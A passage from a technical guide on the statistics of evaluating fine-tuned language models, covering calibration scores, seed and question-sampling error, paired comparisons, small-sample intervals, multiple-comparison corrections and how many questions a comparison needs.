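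The Brier score has an upper limit, so it is much less sensitive than NLL to confident mistakes. A wrong answer scores 0.98 at a confidence of 0.99 and almost exactly 1 at 0.9999. This makes the Brier score steadier on small sets, but it barely distinguishes these two mistakes, and the difference could matter where a system acts without review on its most confident answers. When NLL and the Brier score rank two methods differently, looking at the five or ten questions with the largest losses usually shows why. Some of those questions may have wrong answer keys.

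### Which scores to report

Average confidence minus accuracy is worth reporting in every table, although few papers do so. It needs no bins, has no upward bias, and distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. For a calibrated model with evenly spread confidences, its standard error is about 4.4 points with 96 questions and 1.9 with 500. It can't entirely replace ECE, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

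| Score | What to print with it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Number of questions scored |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | Standard error |
| ECE | Number and type of bins, simulated noise floor and 95% threshold |
| NLL | Uniform-guess line |
| Brier score | Which version, and its uniform-guess line where there is one |
| Discrimination: the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one | Numbers of correct and incorrect answers |

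ECE with fifteen equal-width bins is still useful for comparison with earlier papers. On 100 to 300 questions, a second version of ECE could sensibly use about five equal-count bins, if the researcher fixes the number of bins before looking at the scores. On sets of several hundred questions or more, a debiased or smoothed score is worth adding. On 96 questions, the Brier score and the difference between average confidence and accuracy should be the main measures.

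## Deciding whether one method beats another

In the BLoB results of Wang and colleagues, LoRA fine-tuning with weight decay has an accuracy of 44.79 ± 0.00 on college chemistry. The number after the ± sign is the seed spread, the standard deviation over repeated training runs. A spread of zero looks like perfect precision, but it only means that every run got the same number of questions right, apparently 43 out of 96. On another 96 chemistry questions of the same kind, the model could easily have got 38 or 48 right. The standard error that comes from the choice of questions is

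$$\sqrt{\frac{0.448 \times 0.552}{96}} \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 55%.

### Why more seeds don't reduce the question error

Suppose a model always gets 35% of the questions right and 45% wrong, whatever the training seed. On the remaining 20%, it is right in half of the training runs. Let $q_i$ be the share of runs that get question $i$ right. The average accuracy over $S$ runs on the same $n$ questions then has a variance of

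$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{n} + \frac{\text{average of } q(1-q)}{S\,n}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the seeds. Only the second contains $S$.

| Runs on the same 96 questions | Error from seeds (points) | Error from questions (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Very many | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Treating the three runs as 288 separate answers would give a standard error of 2.9 points, which is much too small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025; unrelated to BLoB) makes the same split and notes that changing the training seed can't measure the error from the choice of questions. The measured spread across seeds is also imprecise, because with three runs the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one.

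On larger test sets, the choice of training seed can affect scores more than the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated LoRA training with different seeds and tested the models on 1,000 items. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error of ±3.4 points. With 96 items, the sampling error would be about ±11 points, probably larger than the variation between runs. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), seed variation and sampling error were similar in size.

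A confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of questions can mislead, because results also vary with the training seed. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples changed the test score by 0.010 with one seed, and the 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.020 excluded zero. The effect disappeared after retraining with new seeds.

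Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, distinguish two questions that a comparison can answer: which method does better on these particular test questions, and which does better on all questions of this kind. Most readers of a chemistry score want the answer to the second, but more training runs are enough to settle only the first. If a method happens to suit the 96 questions in the test, its advantage doesn't shrink with more runs, and the spread across seeds doesn't reveal it.

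### Comparing two methods on the same questions

The accuracies in BLoB's chemistry column range from 40.6% to 44.8%, a gap smaller than the standard error of one entry. The differences could still be real, because all the methods answered largely the same questions. A hard set lowers every score, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between two methods on each question, then averaging those differences.

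Suppose method A gets 43 of 96 questions right and method B gets 49. A always assigns a probability of 0.85 to its answer and 0.05 to each other option, while B assigns 0.55 to its answer and 0.15 to each other option. The last column is A's loss on a question minus B's, where loss is $-\ln p$ and $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct option. Positive numbers therefore favour B.

| Outcome | Questions | B's gain in accuracy | B's reduction in NLL |
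|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 38 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Only A right | 5 | −1 | −1.73 |
| Only B right | 11 | +1 | +2.40 |
| Both wrong | 42 | 0 | +1.10 |

B's average gain in accuracy is 6/96, or 6.3 points. The standard error of a paired difference is the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which gives 4.1 points here. Treating the two scores as independent would give 7.2 points. The paired 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the test doesn't show that B is more accurate.

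An exact test leads to the same conclusion. Only the 16 questions that one method got right and the other got wrong help distinguish the methods. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur 21% of the time. B would have needed to win at least 13 of the 16 to bring that probability below 5%.

The NLL result is much clearer. B reduces NLL by 0.49 on average, with a standard error of 0.11 and an interval from 0.27 to 0.71. The same 96 questions are therefore enough to show that B's probabilities are better, but not to determine whether its answers are more accurate. Most of the reduction in NLL comes from the 42 questions that both methods got wrong, where B was less confident.

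Published tables rarely include per-question results, so readers can't repeat this calculation. Wang compared many pairs of language models and found that on most evaluations, the per-question difference in correctness has a variance of about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy. The standard error of a paired difference is therefore about as large as that of a single score. On BLoB's chemistry questions, it would be about 5 points. Two fine-tuned versions of the same model probably disagree less often than two unrelated models, so the standard error of their difference may be smaller.

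Wang also found that when answers are sampled, most of the paired error usually comes from models answering the same question differently each time. In the tier tests, a trained model gives the same probabilities every time, so the only comparable variation comes from retraining.

### Resampling both questions and seeds

The calculation above compares one trained model with another. To compare the methods that produced them, the researcher needs several runs of each and can use the bootstrap. With three runs per method, each repetition has four steps:

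1. Draw 96 questions with replacement, and use the same draw for both methods.
2. Draw three runs of A and three runs of B with replacement.
3. Average each method's score over the drawn questions and runs.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

After about 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling both start from a finished plain fine-tuned model, so a researcher comparing either of them with plain fine-tuning should draw the two versions of each run as a pair. Runs from two separate training methods aren't paired in this way just because they share a seed number. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that one seed can have very different effects on different methods.

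Resampling the seeds can change the conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which studies models trained on long series of personal and household records, reports a difference of 0.0037 over five seeds. Averaging the seeds before resampling gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reports a null result.

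With only three runs to resample, the bootstrap understates the variance between seeds by a third on average, because it measures the spread around the average of those same three runs. Counting wins doesn't solve the problem of having so few runs either. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win all three paired runs a quarter of the time. With five runs, one method will win them all one time in 16, which is still above 5%.

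### Resampled ECE needs a correction

NLL, the Brier score and accuracy are averages over questions, so their resampled values centre on the measured values. ECE is already too high when measured on a small set, and resampling raises it further.

This bias doesn't cancel when you subtract one method's ECE from another's. Suppose one model is perfectly calibrated and another is overconfident by 20 points in every bin, each with 96 answers spread evenly over 12 bins. Their expected ECEs are 12 and 21, so the measured difference is about 9 points instead of the true 20. After resampling, the averages rise to about 16 and 24, and the difference shrinks to about 7, which is where a percentile interval would centre.

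The usual bootstrap correction assumes that resampling distorts the measured difference as much as the original sampling distorted the true one. Here resampling moved the difference from 9 to 7, so the correction adds 2 to the measured 9 and gives 11, which is better but still far from the true difference of 20. For a small set, resampling a score with little bias, such as the debiased squared error, works better. Average confidence minus accuracy also works well if both models are clearly overconfident.

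Researchers can test a difference in ordinary ECE with random swaps. For each shuffle, they swap the two methods' confidences and outcomes on each question with probability one half, then recompute both ECEs. If fewer than 5% of several thousand shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Both methods have the same expected bias after shuffling, so the noise floor doesn't invalidate the test. However, the test assumes that the methods are interchangeable in every way, so a difference in accuracy could also produce a small percentage.

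### Intervals for small question sets

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is unreliable for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions.

They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy. They then counted how often different kinds of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on a normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely, including for the F1 score, which, like ECE, isn't a simple average.

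For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. The Wilson interval, with $\hat{a}$ as the measured accuracy and $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat{a} + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After $k$ correct answers out of $n$, it takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters $1 + k$ and $1 + n - k$. On 96 questions, the two intervals have almost the same limits.

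| Correct answers | Normal interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 43 of 96 | 34.8 to 54.7 | 35.2 to 54.7 |
| 94 of 96 | 95.1 to 100.8 | 92.7 to 99.4 |
| 96 of 96 | 100 to 100 | 96.2 to 100 |

The choice of interval matters for strong models on easy sets, where the normal interval can extend beyond 100% or shrink to zero width. It makes little difference at 45% accuracy, which is Llama-2-7B's score on chemistry.

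For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model that estimates both accuracies and the correlation between the two methods' results. In their simulations, its intervals had better coverage on small sets than the paired normal interval and the bootstrap. The main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the intervals assume. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions and fixed accuracies, some Bayesian intervals were too wide, but the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal ones. The paired Bayesian and normal intervals performed very similarly when the two models had equal accuracy.

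In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Most of his examples have thousands of questions, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both recommend error bars and question-by-question comparisons of models.

Miller also shows that correlations between questions can matter far more than the choice of formula. Questions that share a passage or source aren't independent, so he uses clustered standard errors, which account for the correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are also too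 small when there are few questions.

A rough adjustment is to divide the number of questions by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. For 125 problems, each asked in four languages, with a correlation of 0.7, the design effect is 3.1, so the 500 questions give about as much information as 161 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of grouping on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Accuracy on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 percentage points when they came from 10.

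The same applies when the model answers a question under several option orders. Four rotations of 96 questions still count as 96 questions, so the researcher should average each question's scores over its rotations before calculating the error.

### Combining the subjects in a tier

Pooling subjects makes a comparison more precise, but which method scores higher can depend on how the subjects are weighted. Suppose method B scores 3 points higher than method A on law and 2 points lower on each of health, computer science and engineering. If every question counts equally, B is ahead by 0.3 points, because law has 1,763 of the 3,860 questions. If every subject counts equally, B is behind by 0.75 points.

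Equal weights are easier to interpret, since the number of questions in each group reflects how many the students happened to collect, but they give a less precise estimate. If one method is right and the other wrong on 16% of questions in every group, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.6 points when weighted by question and 1.0 with equal weights. Nearly two thirds of the variance with equal weights comes from the 145 engineering questions. The researcher should choose the weights before seeing the results and report each subject separately.

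Resampling should keep the number of questions from each subject fixed. Qiu tested this on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems labelled by subject and level. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when the mix of subjects and levels was fixed, but only 58% of the time when it changed between draws.

An interval computed with a fixed mix of subjects applies only to the subjects in the test, because it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing them. Two or four subjects are too few to fix this by resampling whole subjects. Qiu resampled whole projects in a set of programming tasks from different software projects, and the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. A result on chemistry and physics therefore can't show statistically that a method would also win on law.

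### The best of many cells

Papers usually print the best score in each column in bold, and Miller notes that they often do so without any significance test. Every column has a best score, even if all the methods are equally good. If nine methods were equally accurate and the difference between any two had a standard error of 4.1 points, the highest score would on average be about 4 points above the mean of all nine. In BLoB's chemistry column, the highest accuracy is only 2 points above the mean. The lead expected by chance would be smaller there because scores are averaged over seeds and three of the nine rows are versions of BLoB, but the bold entry is still very weak evidence that one method is more accurate than the others.

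The chance of a false positive grows with the number of comparisons. Comparing one new method with six baselines on five question sets and three scores takes 90 tests. If there were no real differences, four or five tests would be significant at the 5% level, and about half of those would favour the new method.

The best protection against false positives is to name one main comparison before running the test, such as NLL on the whole large-shift tier against the strongest baseline. For a few further comparisons, Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The researcher sorts the $k$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2, only the first comparison is significant, because 0.012 is below its limit of 0.017 but 0.03 is above its limit of 0.025. *evalci* (2026)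 describes a Python library that uses established statistical methods to compare language model evaluations.

A difference that fails the test doesn't show that two methods are equally good. To support a claim that one method is "on par" with another, Knopov and Shvai fix a margin in advance and require the 90% interval for the difference to lie inside it. In one of their examples, two ways of training an image model differed by less than 0.006 on a score that runs from 0 to 1, and the margin was 0.01. With two runs per method, the chance of confirming equivalence was only about 3%. Even if the methods were identical, raising that chance to 80% would have required about 12 runs each.

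### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for planning a paired comparison. When each model gives one fixed answer per question, it reduces to

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $v$ is the variance of the per-question differences. The constants correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracy, $v$ is approximately the share of questions on which exactly one of the two methods is right.

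| True difference in accuracy | Same questions, methods disagree on 15% | Same questions, methods disagree on 25% | Separate question sets (questions in each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,900 | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 470 | 790 | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 120 | 200 | 390 |

The table assumes independent questions, a single planned comparison and no variation between seeds. The 25% column follows Wang's rule for models with about 50% accuracy, and the last column also assumes 50% accuracy. In Miller's example, with a variance of 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

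If two methods disagree on 15% of questions, a comparison using 96 chemistry questions can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. The smallest reliably detectable difference is about 6 points with the 299 ARC-Challenge validation questions, about 3 with the 1,172 test questions, and just under 2 with the 3,860 questions in the full original large-shift tier.

Seed variation limits how small a difference a comparison can detect, however many questions it uses. If each method's true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per method can't reliably detect a difference below about 2.3 points. Eight runs per method lower that limit to about 1.4 points.

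The same formula works for NLL if a pilot run provides an estimate of the variance. In the example of methods A and B, the per-question difference in NLL had a standard deviation of 1.09, so detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 930 questions. The formula gives only about 40 questions for the actual difference of 0.49, but with so few questions, a few confident mistakes could make the normal approximation unreliable.
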